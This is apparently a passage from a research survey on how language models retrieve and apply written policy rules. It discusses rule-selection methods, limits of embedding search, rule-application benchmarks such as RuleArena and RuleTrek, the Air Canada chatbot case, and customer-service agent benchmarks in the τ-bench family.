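On the Wikipedia task, a language model judged that TAG fixed 73 of the 107 sentences and the best similarity search fixed 65. Two people also rated the rewrites of 40 sentences without knowing which system had produced them. They judged that TAG had fixed about 92%, the model with all the rules 85%, and similarity search with 20 passages 65%. However, TAG's rewrites lost slightly more of the original content.

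The model did better with all the rules in its prompt than with any of the similarity searches, and TAG beat that approach by only five sentences. This policy is about 15,000 words long, so all the rules fit easily in a prompt. For a document this size, turning the text into clear rules and including them all may be good enough.

### The unit and the criterion

TAG differs from standard retrieval in two ways. It retrieves rules instead of passages, and it selects them by applicability instead of similarity. To separate the two effects, Sun and colleagues tried all four combinations on the Wikipedia sentences, using a smaller model, Qwen3-30B. These are the shares of violations it fixed:

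| | Selected by similarity | Selected by applicability |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | 53.3% | 59.8% |
| Rules | 54.2% | 64.5% |

Replacing passages with rules made almost no difference when the system selected them by similarity. Selecting them by whether they applied added 6.5 points with passages and 10.3 with rules. So the benefit seems to come mainly from checking whether a rule applies, and clean rules make that easier.

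The size of the effect is much less certain. The 53.3% comes from a search that returned 20 passages, and with 15 passages the same model fixed 58.9% of the 107 sentences. Selecting passages by applicability fixed only one sentence more than the 15-passage search. The full system fixed six more, but it also gave the model more rules, an average of 33 compared with 21 for similarity.

Another control supports the focus on conditions. The team replaced the question about the condition with the more usual question of whether the rule was relevant to the sentence. DeepSeek-V4 then fixed 63.6% of violations, about the same as with all the rules and less than TAG's 68.2%. This suggests that having a language model choose the rules isn't enough. The comparison is imperfect because the model that judged relevance also saw the actions.

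The conditions also need to be worded so that they can be checked, because one such as "when the contract is sufficiently large" matches too many cases. When the team left out the step that makes conditions checkable, the number of rules that Qwen3-30B received for each basketball problem rose from 14 to 34, and its accuracy fell from 35.9% to 29.2%.

### Where the gain disappears

TAG barely improved the style of the Python programs. Sun and colleagues explain that style rules resemble the code they govern, so a similarity search already finds many of them.

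The basketball result is even weaker evidence. Of the 156 problems, DeepSeek-V4 solved 69 with TAG, 68 with the best similarity search and 67 with no retrieval. For a score near 44% on 156 problems, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so the test can't show whether TAG helped. The smaller model solved 56 with TAG, 51 with the best search and 47 with no retrieval, but these wider gaps are also weak evidence.

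The differences are larger than in the total when the problems are grouped by number of transactions. On the 61 problems with one transaction, DeepSeek-V4 solved 40 with TAG and 30 with the search that did best overall. On the 69 problems with two, it solved 25 with TAG and 32 with that search. It did badly with both methods on the 26 problems with three or more, solving 4 with TAG and 6 with the search.

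Sun and colleagues conclude that TAG helps when finding the rule is the main difficulty, and that better selection can't fix errors in combining rules. That fits the poor scores on the longest problems, but it doesn't explain why TAG did worse than similarity search on problems with two transactions. Perhaps the passages kept some surrounding text that explained how the rules fit together, or perhaps the difference is chance.

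### When the wrong text is good enough

A model can sometimes make the right decision even when the search misses the governing rule. Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested this in *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead*, using simulated conversations from the τ-bench benchmark between airline customers and an automated agent. They stopped each conversation before the agent acted and had a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, decide whether the agent should go ahead, check something first or refuse.

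The model received a short summary of the request, the evidence so far and the type of action, along with the governing rule. The researchers trained it with the correct rule, but in the main test they replaced that rule with the text that a similarity search ranked first among 122 candidates.

The search ranked the exact rule first in only 6 of 85 cases (7%), and the rule's median rank was about 45. Yet the model decided about as well with the retrieved text as with the correct rule. Its macro-F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of the three decisions equal weight, was 0.58 with the retrieved text, 0.60 with the correct rule, 0.32 with a random text, and 0.21 with no text.

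The retrieved text was therefore useful, even though it was usually the wrong rule. One annotator examined the 79 texts that did not match and judged 59 of them inapplicable. Only ten were sufficient for the decision, and those came from two of the benchmark's tasks. But many of the candidates are statements, about a booking for instance, rather than rules, and a statement that fits the customer's situation may help a model decide. The retrieved texts were also about twice as long as the random ones, which may explain part of their advantage.

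Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein present this as a warning to developers, who often measure how frequently a search finds the designated rule and use that to predict how well the whole system will decide. In this test, that prediction would have been far too pessimistic, so it is better to measure the decisions directly.

The 7% figure supports the claim that similarity is a poor guide to applicability, and the other results do not rebut it. The study does not establish that the wrong text is as good as the right rule. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.23 to +0.21, so the retrieved text could be much worse or much better. All 85 cases also come from 15 tasks. With some other training settings, the model did better with the correct rule by about 0.15.

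The model also had only three options to choose from, so it could refuse for the wrong reason and still be right. The shop has to get the deadline, the fee and the form of the refund right for the same customer, so it is less likely to succeed by luck.

In the airline test, the governing rule was among the top five results in half of the cases where the agent should refuse, but in none of the cases where it should go ahead. Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein suggest that this is because prohibitions use more distinctive language. The groups are small, with 18 and 24 cases, but the result is worrying because a system that finds prohibitions more easily than permissions would tend to turn away people like the headphones customer, whose case depends on a permission.

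### How much one embedding can represent

Part of the problem may be the embeddings themselves, because a standard embedding represents a whole text as a single point in space. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that this limits which combinations of passages a search can return.

Suppose a collection has *n* passages and a question may require any *k* of them. For every set of *k*, there should be some question embedding that scores all of its members higher than every other passage, by a gap of at least 2γ. The number of dimensions *d*, which is how many numbers each embedding contains, must then satisfy:

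$$d\ \ge\ \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The term in the numerator counts the different sets of *k* passages. The proof shows that the question embeddings for any two different sets must be at least 2γ apart. A space of *d* dimensions can hold only a limited number of points that far apart, so more sets require more dimensions.

Small sets require few dimensions. A thousand passages form 499,500 pairs, and with γ at 0.1 the formula gives a minimum of 6 dimensions. For sets of 1,000 passages from a million, the minimum is 3,296, more than most embeddings have. Real requirements are higher than these minimums. When the researchers gave a program the correct pairings and let it place the points freely, it needed more than 18 dimensions to handle every pair from 100 passages, while the theorem's minimum is 4. Even so, they estimate that 512 dimensions would be enough for every pair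 from about 500,000 passages, far more than a company's returns policy contains.

Existing models fail long before they reach this limit. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short descriptions of what invented people like, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?", each with two correct answers. Embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct descriptions into their top 100 results. BM25, which matches words, was almost perfect. But on a small version with 46 people, its score fell by 89% when the researchers replaced the words in the descriptions with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses".

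Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a reranker, answered all 1,000 questions on the small version correctly when given all 46 descriptions at once. A lack of dimensions can't explain why the embedding models failed on it, since twelve dimensions are enough to represent the small version and the models had hundreds or thousands.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, looked for what limits retrieval on 20 datasets. They kept the document embeddings fixed and used the known correct documents to calculate the best embedding they could find for each question. On nearly every dataset, these embeddings retrieved at least 95% of the correct documents, while real encoders rarely retrieved more than half. Training helped much less on new questions than on those used for training. On one difficult benchmark, a trained encoder found 98% of the correct documents for the training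 questions and 25% for the others.

For most collections, then, the embedding space contains a point that would retrieve the right passages, but the encoder fails to place the question there. To place the headphones message at the point that would retrieve rules 4 and 5, the encoder would have to treat silence on one side as a fault and take account of a gift card that the message does not mention.

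Rules pose a further problem because their conditions often combine several requirements. Rule 3, for example, covers items that are electronic, opened and not faulty. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) studies conditions such as "black or cream, and denim or satin", where a product must meet every requirement but can meet each in several ways. It proves that for some families of such conditions, the size of a single embedding must grow exponentially with the number of requirements. If the system stores many embeddings for each text, the total size grows much more slowly.

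They also tested this on 50,000 invented products. One of their models, Jina Embeddings v4, can produce either one embedding per text or one per token. After training, the per-token version found about twice as many of the correct products in its top two results as the single-embedding version. A search for rules reverses the roles, since the documents contain the conditions and the question contains the facts. Embeddings are compared the same way in both directions, so the same difficulty should arise. More embeddings improve the ranking, but the system still ranks texts and does not establish that any condition holds.

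### When finding the rule takes reasoning

A person who reads the headphones message easily infers that the headphones are faulty and looks for a rule about faulty goods, which leads to rule 4. *BRIGHT* (Su, Yen et al., 2024) is a benchmark of 1,384 questions that need such an inference, often a much harder one. In one part, the question is a maths problem, and the relevant documents are solved problems that use the same theorem in a different setting. A problem about trains may need the same theorem as one about bank accounts, but a different theorem from another problem about trains.

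The embedding model that led a standard ranking in May 2024 scored 59.0 out of 100 on ordinary search tasks and 18.3 on BRIGHT. The score is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. That model is old, but in 2026 Wikum and colleagues' trained encoder found only 25% of the correct documents for new questions on BRIGHT.

Su and colleagues improved retrieval by having a language model reason about the question before the search. They asked it to identify the essential problem, think about what a relevant document would contain and draft an answer. Searching with that text instead of the original question raised scores by up to 12.2 points, though the best score was still below 30. BM25 gained the most, perhaps because it works with whatever words it is given, whereas the embedding models had not been trained on queries of this kind.

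In law, the facts of a case and the rule that governs them may share hardly any words. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, made two collections to test this. One pairs about 3,000 questions from past and practice American bar exams, each with a short fictional story, with about 857,000 passages to search. The other pairs 6,853 yes-or-no questions on housing law in different states with 1.8 million passages from state statutes.

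On a measure of wording shared between questions and the passages that support their answers, bar-exam questions scored 0.07 and housing questions 0.09, compared with 0.27 for Natural Questions, a set of Google searches. Two existing legal benchmarks scored about the same as Natural Questions because they take their search questions from judges' opinions. A judge who cites a case often summarises its rule in similar words, which makes the case easy to find, but a tenant with a problem has no such summary to search with.

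BM25 did poorly on the new collections. Here too, results improved when a language model first wrote out its reasoning about the legal issue and the search used that text. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that bar-exam stories are shorter and more stylised than the facts lawyers deal with.

The same method would probably help the shop. A model that wrote "the headphones appear to be defective, so look for rules on faulty goods" would bring rule 4 much closer to the top. But the method works best for rules the model can predict. Most shops have a rule about faulty goods, so a model will look for one. It is less likely to look for a special rule on gift-card purchases, especially if it has no information about how the customer paid.

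### When rules refer to other rules

Even the right rule may not be enough to decide a case, because statutes often leave definitions, thresholds and exceptions to other provisions. For example, a fire-safety law might require sprinklers in buildings of a certain class, while a separate decree defines that class. Someone asking whether a small hotel needs sprinklers would need both texts. But the decree may contain only a table of floor areas, with no mention of sprinklers, so a search based on the question could easily miss it.

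*Beyond Case Law* (2026) calls this the statutory retrieval gap and tests it with SearchFireSafety, a benchmark on fire-safety regulation. The benchmark includes real questions whose expert answers depend on following a chain of citations. A system can find the whole chain by storing the citations as links between provisions and following them from the passages that the first search returns, which improved retrieval in the paper's tests.

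The benchmark also has artificial questions that come with only part of the legal text needed to answer them, to test whether a model will decline to answer. Current models did not reliably avoid hallucinating on these questions. In practice, the same problem can arise when a search finds a rule but not the provision that completes it.

Following citations helps only where the drafters included them. Rule 4 of the shop's policy, on faulty goods, does not cite rule 5, so a system that found rule 4 would still need another way to discover that the refund must be in store credit.

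## Given the right rules, do language models apply them correctly?

Even when the search succeeds and all five of the shop's rules are in the prompt, the model has to work out what they mean together for this customer. To test that ability separately from retrieval, researchers give a model the documents it needs, known as gold documents. Some tests supply only the rules that the case requires, while others supply a whole rulebook from which the model has to pick out the applicable rules.

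Since 2024, language models have become much better at applying the rules they are given, and they now make no mistakes on some calculations. They still often fail when a case involves many rules or when they have to collect the facts from several files.

### Five decisions about one pair of headphones

The model has to make five decisions in the headphones case. It first has to classify the headphones as electronics, which have a return limit of 14 days instead of the usual 30. It then has to compare that limit with the 20 days since delivery and determine that the limit has passed. But one side is silent, so the headphones are faulty, and the 90-day limit for faulty items overrides the 14-day one. The customer opened the headphones, which would normally incur a 15% fee, but faulty items are exempt. Finally, the customer paid by gift card, so the $200 comes back as store credit.

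A model that has the right rules can still give the same wrong answers that a failed search can produce. It will refuse the refund if it stops at the 14-day limit, refund $170 if it charges the fee, or refund $200 in cash if it overlooks the gift card. The shop could cite a line of its policy to support any of these answers.

A test that checks only final answers will miss some errors. For example, a model that mistook the headphones for ordinary goods would still reach the correct answer of $200 in store credit.

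Even a model that rarely slips can get many cases wrong, because each case gives it several chances. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the probability that it gets all *n* steps right is:

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right})=p^{\,n}$$

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would get 77% of five-step cases entirely right (0.95⁵) and 63% of nine-step cases. To get 95% of nine-step cases entirely right, it would need to be right 99.4% of the time at each step.

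The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is probably false in many cases. A model that doesn't realise the headphones are faulty is likely to get both the deadline and the fee wrong. When errors cluster like this, more of the other cases are entirely right, so the formula underestimates the share of cases without any error. With five steps that are each 95% accurate, that share could range from 75%, if no two errors occur in the same case, to 95%, if they always occur together.

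Errors can cluster because later steps use the results of earlier ones. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) tested what happens when an intermediate result is wrong. They gave three models 69 bankruptcy cases and asked how much of a couple's property was not protected from creditors. The original dataset supplied intermediate amounts as solved steps, but some were too low. For example, it counted only $4,450 of an $8,200 car as protected, although the couple could claim that exemption twice.

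With these amounts in the prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 50 of the 69 cases correctly. With corrected amounts, it answered 68 correctly. The other two models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, did about equally well with either set. When Xiao and Cai left the intermediate amounts out, all three models answered every case correctly, so they could do the whole calculation without help. A wrong step can therefore spoil the rest of a calculation, at least for some models. But the wrong amounts here came from the prompt, and a model may be more likely to accept a wrong figure it is given than to repeat such an error in its own working.

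### Most rules right, most answers wrong

Sun and colleagues took their basketball problems from the benchmark that Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2024) introduced in *RULEARENA*. The full benchmark has 816 problems and 95 real rules: 10 on American Airlines baggage fees, 54 on NBA transactions and 31 on American income tax. The problems have three levels of difficulty, and the harder ones involve more bags, transactions or tax forms. The prompt contained all the rules for the subject, up to 20,000 tokens, so the models had to select the relevant rules but not retrieve them.

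Zhou and colleagues measured selection and application separately. Let *R* be the set of rules that a problem requires, *U* the set that the model used, and *C* the set that it used correctly. Then:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|U\cap R|}{|R|}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|U\cap R|}{|U|}\qquad \text{application}=\frac{|C|}{|U|}$$

The headphones case requires rules 1, 2, 4 and 5. A model that uses rules 1, 2 and 4 correctly but overlooks the gift card gets the wrong answer, with a recall of 75% and precision and application both at 100%. A model that uses all four but also charges the fee gets the wrong answer too, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 80%.

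The models of 2024 scored well on these measures but badly on final answers. On the hardest tax problems, with a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4o used 89.3% of the required rules and correctly applied 98.2% of the rules it used, but it got none of the 100 final answers right. On the hardest baggage problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 71.8% of the required rules and correctly applied 97.2% of the rules it used, but it got only 11% of the final answers right.

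Errors in applying rules could by themselves explain many of the wrong answers. On the easiest tax problems, without a worked example, GPT-4o used every required rule and applied 96.5% of them correctly, but only 42% of its answers were right. The formula above gives about the same result for 24 independent steps, each with a 96.5% chance of being correct. The measures are approximate because GPT-4o also read the responses to decide which rules each model had used.

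Models most often overlooked rules that apply only in some circumstances. For example, a bag that is both too heavy and too large incurs only the higher of two fees, but models often added them together. They made the most mistakes when applying rules that combine several earlier results. In basketball, they also confused similar rules, such as the salary exceptions for teams above and below the salary cap, and precision was only 47% to 68%, compared with 100% for baggage and tax.

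All the models became clearly less accurate when Zhou and colleagues added irrelevant rules by including tax forms filled with zeros, which had no effect on the tax owed. Adding the same amount of meaningless text made little difference. Putting the whole policy in the prompt can therefore reduce accuracy, even when it fits.

### Later scores on the same problems

These results are now out of date. The 2025 version of the paper by Zhou, Hua and colleagues adds o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Without a worked example, it got 54%, 37% and 21% of the baggage problems right at the three levels, compared with 2%, 0% and 0% for GPT-4o.

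The tax scores have risen even more. In the 2024 test, the best model solved 80 of the 300 tax problems with a worked example. In November 2026, Xiao and Cai reported that GPT-6 Luna solved 241, Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 209 and Gemma 4 31B solved 195. None of these is its maker's strongest model.

Xiao and Cai also found that some of the remaining errors were in the benchmark. On one line of the tax form, the taxpayer must subtract one amount from another and enter zero if the result is negative. The program that produced the reference answers left out this instruction. In one case, the omission turned a tax bill of $703 into a refund of $387, so a model that followed the form was marked wrong. Correcting this changed 27 of the 300 reference answers and raised the three scores to 261, 224 and 220. The 2024 scores probably suffer from the same fault, but 27 answers can't account for a rise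 from 80 to more than 200.

Other recent scores are much lower. *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) tested four open-weight models with all the rules in the prompt. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 38% of the baggage problems, 7% of the tax problems and 25% of the basketball problems.

The way Nair and colleagues ran the test probably explains much of the gap. They used weaker models, whose answers to the tax problems averaged only 28 tokens, which leaves almost no room for written working. They also accepted only exact matches, although in 94 of the 300 baggage problems the rules permit two or three different totals, depending on which bag counts as the free one. A model could therefore follow the policy and still be marked wrong.

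Progress has been smallest on the basketball problems, where even the best method Sun and colleagues tried solved fewer than half. *DeonticBench* (2026), which covers federal taxes, baggage fees, immigration and housing law, also reports that leading models do poorly on its harder problems.

### When the model has to collect the facts

RuleArena presents the facts of each case together in the prompt. In practice, they are often in several places, like the shop's customer messages and order records. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) is a harder benchmark built around this problem. The facts of its 240 cases are in spreadsheets, logs, forms and other files, and each case involves nine rules on average. GPT-6 Astra drafted the cases from real rule documents, and human experts checked and solved them.

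Eleven models attempted the cases in three settings. In the first, the model had to identify the applicable rules in the original documents and say how they depended on each other. In the second, it received a verified list of the rules and their dependencies and had to apply them to answer the case. In the third, it had to identify the rules and their dependencies itself, then apply them. In every setting, the model could search the files and run programs, and it had up to 30 minutes per case.

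GPT-6.1 Sol had the best average in all three settings, with 62.5 for identifying rules, 60.4 for applying supplied rules and 55.3 for doing both. Its results varied greatly by subject:

| Subject | Average number of rules | Identify rules | Apply supplied rules | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 12.2 | 65.4 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| Games | 5.6 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 72.0 |
| Software policy | 7.7 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 59.3 |
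| Cybersecurity | 7.1 | 64.8 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Procurement | 8.7 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 26.9 |
| Database administration | 13.9 | 47.3 | 25.2 | 25.5 |
| All cases | 9.1 | 62.5 | 60.4 | 55.3 |

The scores in the last two columns depend on both correctness and reasoning. A grading model marked each answer right or wrong and graded its reasoning on the use of facts, the application of rules, the calculations and the evidence. Each answer's score is the product of the two, so a wrong answer scores 0 however good its reasoning, while a right answer with mediocre reasoning might score 70. GPT-6.1 Sol must therefore have answered at least 60.4% of the cases correctly with the rules supplied, and probably somewhat more. The scores for identifying rules are on a different scale, so comparing the 62.5 with the 60.4 doesn't show which task is harder.

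Across the eleven models, the mean score for doing both fell from 76.5 on cases with at most three rules to 23.6 on cases with at least fourteen. This is close to the drop that compounding errors would produce. A model with a 76.5% chance of getting three independent steps right would get each step right 91.5% of the time, and would get fourteen steps right 29% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the scores include the grade for reasoning and the longer cases come disproportionately from certain subjects.

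The number of rules can't be the whole explanation, though. Tax cases have nearly as many rules as database cases, but with the rules supplied, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 86.4 on tax and 25.2 on databases. By the same rough calculation, applying each rule correctly 98.8% of the time in tax and 90.6% of the time in databases would produce that gap. Tax may be easier because its rules mostly describe a fixed calculation, while the right database operation often depends on the system's current state.

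Supplying the rules raised the eleven models' average scores by only 3 to 10 points compared with having the models find the rules themselves. In one tax case, a taxpayer had a short-term loss of $5,000 and a long-term gain of $35,000, which must be combined under the rules into a net gain of $30,000. When Qwen3.8 Flash had to find the rules itself, it missed this rule, treated the loss as the total and calculated a tax of $16,564. With the rules supplied, it calculated the correct tax of $15,644.

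In another case, from a role-playing game, Qwen3.8 Flash found the right rule but applied it wrongly. In the game, a magical ward saves a patient the first time an injury would be critical, and then ends. The model treated the ward as still active after it had saved the patient once. The patient should have died from later injuries and been revived by a spell, but in the model's answer the patient never died, so the spell had no effect. GPT-6.1 Sol kept track of the ward and got the case right.

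Yuan and colleagues also looked for the earliest decisive error in each of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures when it had to do both tasks. In 54.9% of these failures, that error was choosing the wrong rules despite having the relevant text. Supplying the rules still produced a gain of only 5 points, probably because many of those cases would have gone wrong at a later step anyway. The category also includes missing an exception or a dependency between rules, which a model can still do when given the complete list.

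Even when RuleTrek supplies the rules, the model still has to gather the facts, so the scores don't measure rule application alone. Gathering the facts may be a large part of the difficulty. GPT-6 Luna got 87% of RuleArena's tax problems right after the correction, but scored only 59.8 on RuleTrek's tax cases with the rules supplied. The problems and the scoring differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

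The team did not test any Claude model, GPT-6 Astra or a current Gemini Pro model, so the best scores may understate what the strongest models could do.

### Mistakes that remain when the model has found every rule

*RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, August 2026) looked more closely at how models combine rules. Its benchmark has 96 written scenarios, each requiring five rules from a pool of 200. The rules began as simple if-then statements from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and book summaries. The team then made them more complicated in five rounds, for example by adding conditions, exceptions and conflicts. The resulting rules are rather artificial and probably harder to follow than most shops' policies.

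A grading model scored each answer out of 100 against a list of criteria. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 53.8, when the five rules came from the same kind of source, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 50.3, when they came from different kinds. Yu and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could, so these scores probably understate what the models can do. The improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview on baggage fees suggests that reasoning could make a large difference.

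Scores fell as the chain of reasoning grew longer. The mean was 68.1 when the longest chain had two steps, 40.0 with three steps and 31.2 with four. Exceptions were the hardest of the six kinds of complication, and models correctly applied only 34.6% of the rules that contained them. The figure for the easiest kind was not much higher, at 42.7%.

In roughly 290 of the 1,056 answers, the model cited all five rules it needed. Yet 65.6% of those answers misapplied at least one rule, and 74.9% failed to connect the steps properly. Yu and colleagues also tested three models with only the five necessary rules in the prompt. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the weaker models, scored 40.5 with those five rules and 25.4 with all 200. Removing the irrelevant rules helped, but the model still lost most of the marks.

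The models were scored on their method as well as their final answers. They did worst on following the same steps as the reference answer, earning 14.2% of the points. A model could lose those points even if it reached the right decision another way. But the models also earned only 36.3% of the points for the final answer, so differences in method don't fully explain the low totals.

Some mistakes have little to do with the difficulty of the rules. *RGDT-Bench* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants to reclaim value added tax on a computer for private use. The model's reasoning correctly stated that the rule excluded such purchases and that the answer should be negative, but its final answer was positive. In a basketball case, the facts did not include one team's total salary, and the model assumed that it was below the salary cap. The shop would have a similar problem if its system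 had no access to the order record and assumed that the customer had paid by card.

### Why tests of policy questions disagree

Two tests of language models on public policy questions seem to give opposite results. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *PolicyLLM* that models were better at applying policies than at remembering them. Their benchmark, PolicyBench, has about 21,000 questions on Chinese and American policy. The eleven models they tested, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored between 42% and 62% on memory and between 66% and 80% on application. Bao and colleagues suggest that the later stages of training improve reasoning more than recall of exact facts.

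Models apply rules better than they remember them, but that doesn't make them reliable at applying them. The memory questions are about details that models often get wrong, such as the date an agreement entered into force. The application questions are mostly multiple-choice or true-or-false, and many need only a short calculation. In one, the cost of a $2 million disaster-relief project rises by 1.91%, and the federal government pays 80%. Finding the local government's share of the increase, $7,640, takes two multiplications. Policy experts who could consult the texts got 90.1% of a sample of the application questions right, better than any of the models did overall.

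*POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested models of about the same age and got less encouraging results. The benchmark's three tasks are finding and interpreting a clause, proposing a solution to a practical problem, and judging whether something complies with a policy. Judging compliance was the hardest, with an average accuracy of 56% in Chinese and 60% in English. Models trained to reason before answering did better than ordinary chat models, averaging 61% on the Chinese compliance questions compared with 49% for the chat models.

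The models had to write their own answers in this test. A grading model accepted an answer only if its main idea and key details matched the reference answer and it added nothing unsupported. In one case, the policy mentioned compliance requirements without specifying them, and two small models invented some.

But the models may have scored low partly because they were unfamiliar with the kind of answer the grader required. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 2,500 questions from the same collection, its accuracy on compliance rose from 51% to 96%. So little training seems unlikely to have made the model almost perfect at judging compliance in general.

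The form of the question probably explains much of the disagreement. Multiple-choice options can show a model what it needs to check. The customer's message about the headphones gives the model no reason to look up how the customer had paid, but adding the options "$200 in store credit" and "$200 in cash" would.

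## How well do customer-service agents find a policy and act on it?

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. Its chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for a partial refund within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after the trip. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the page with this policy.

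Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected both arguments, holding that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers should not have to check one part of it against another. It ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

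The case shows that publishing the right policy doesn't protect a company whose chatbot misstates it. It is not evidence about retrieval, or even about language models, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all.

### From answering to acting

Air Canada's chatbot only gave advice. Companies now also use agents, which are language models that can call programs, known as tools, to search documents and look up or change records. An agent can cancel a flight or pay a refund itself.

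In the headphones case, an agent would have to identify the customer, look up the order, find the shop's rules, and then call the refund tool with the right amount and form of payment.

A customer-service agent has more ways to fail than a model that receives the facts and rules together. It might believe a customer who misremembers the delivery date, or pay the refund before checking how the customer paid. The models in RuleTrek also had to gather facts, but only from files, whereas a customer can leave things out, be wrong or change their mind halfway through. A mistaken refund is also harder to undo than a mistaken answer.

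### Scoring the records and the reliability

The best-known tests of such agents are the τ-bench (tau-bench) family, from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. A second language model plays the customer and is told what to ask for and what to reveal when. The agent has a written policy and tools connected to a mock database. The original version covered a shop and an airline, each with a policy a few pages long.

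When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. In the headphones case, it would check for a return, $200 in store credit and no other changes. The score doesn't depend on how the agent reached that result or how convincingly it explained itself. This makes the scoring objective, but a test that checks only the final records could miss a mistake like the one Air Canada's chatbot made, because an agent can give a customer false information without changing any record.

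Companies also need to know whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again. τ-bench measures this with pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent gets right in all of *k* separate attempts. If the agent makes *n* attempts at each of *T* tasks, and succeeds in *c* of its attempts at task *t*, the estimate is:

$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\binom{c_t}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. If three of four attempts at a task succeed, it is 3/4 for *k* = 1, 3/6 for *k* = 2 and 0 for *k* = 4.

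Two agents with the same pass^1 score can differ greatly on pass^4. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half scores 50% on both. An agent with an even chance on every task also scores 50% on pass^1, but only about 6% on pass^4. Sierra writes in *τ²-bench* that its first benchmark showed how often models that look impressive fail to solve the same task repeatedly.

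### A bank with 698 documents

The early versions of τ-bench gave the agent most of what it needed at the start, so they hardly tested retrieval. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a fictional bank whose policies the agent has to search for. The bank has 698 documents, totaling about 195,000 tokens. Some describe accounts and credit cards for customers, and others set out internal procedures, such as how to replace a lost card or when to waive a fee. Language models wrote most of the text from a structured list of products and rules.

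The benchmark has 97 tasks, which require an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls each. Of the agent's tools, 51 appear only in the documents, so an agent that never finds the procedure for closing an account can't close one. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks confirmed that an agent could reach each expected result using only the gold documents.

One task shows how the rules interact. Jordan Chen, a freelance consultant, makes four requests in this order:

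1. Close a Bronze savings account.
2. Open a business checking account for a new company.
3. Close an Evergreen checking account.
4. Open a new personal savings account.

An agent that handles the requests in this order will fail. The bank does not open business accounts for anyone who has a closed account on record, so completing the first request would block the second. A savings account requires an existing account that is at least 14 days old, and closing the Evergreen account would leave the customer with only one account, which is 12 days old. These rules are in separate documents, and nothing in the four requests points to them.

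The agent therefore has to open both new accounts first, choosing the right ones from requirements that the customer reveals one at a time. The business account must have no monthly fee and no minimum balance, and the savings account must allow up to 15 withdrawals a month. The agent can then move the money out of the old accounts and close them. If the agent proposes this order, the simulated customer objects that closing the old accounts first would be more logical, and the agent has to explain why that won't work. A single wrong account or transfer leaves the database in the wrong state, and the attempt fails.

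### With search and with the right documents

Shi and colleagues compared several ways of giving an agent documents. In two of them, the agent wrote as many search queries as it liked and received the ten best documents for each. One ranked documents by embeddings and the other by shared words, using BM25. A third method stored the documents as files and let the agent explore them with ordinary computer commands, such as one that lists every file containing a certain word. Finally, the team put the gold documents directly in the prompt.

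These are the shares of attempts that succeeded. The column for embeddings gives the better of two embedding models.

| Model | BM25 | Embeddings | File commands | Gold documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.5% | 24.7% | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.8% | 19.6% | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.8% | 17.8% | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.7% | 12.9% | 15.7% | 33.2% |
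| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.6% | 18.6% | 20.6% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 9.5% | 12.4% | 11.6% | 15.7% |

The agents needed the documents, since they solved only about 2% of the tasks without them. Putting the whole collection in the prompt worked less well than searching it, and the models that could fit it all solved at most 12%.

With its best search method, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 15 points lower than with gold documents. GPT-5.2 scored only 7 points lower, and Gemini 3 Pro more than 17. Sierra's own summary, *τ-knowledge*, reports 25.5% with search and roughly 40% with gold documents. Both figures are correct, but the first is for GPT-5.2 and the second is for Claude Opus 4.5, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of search on either model.

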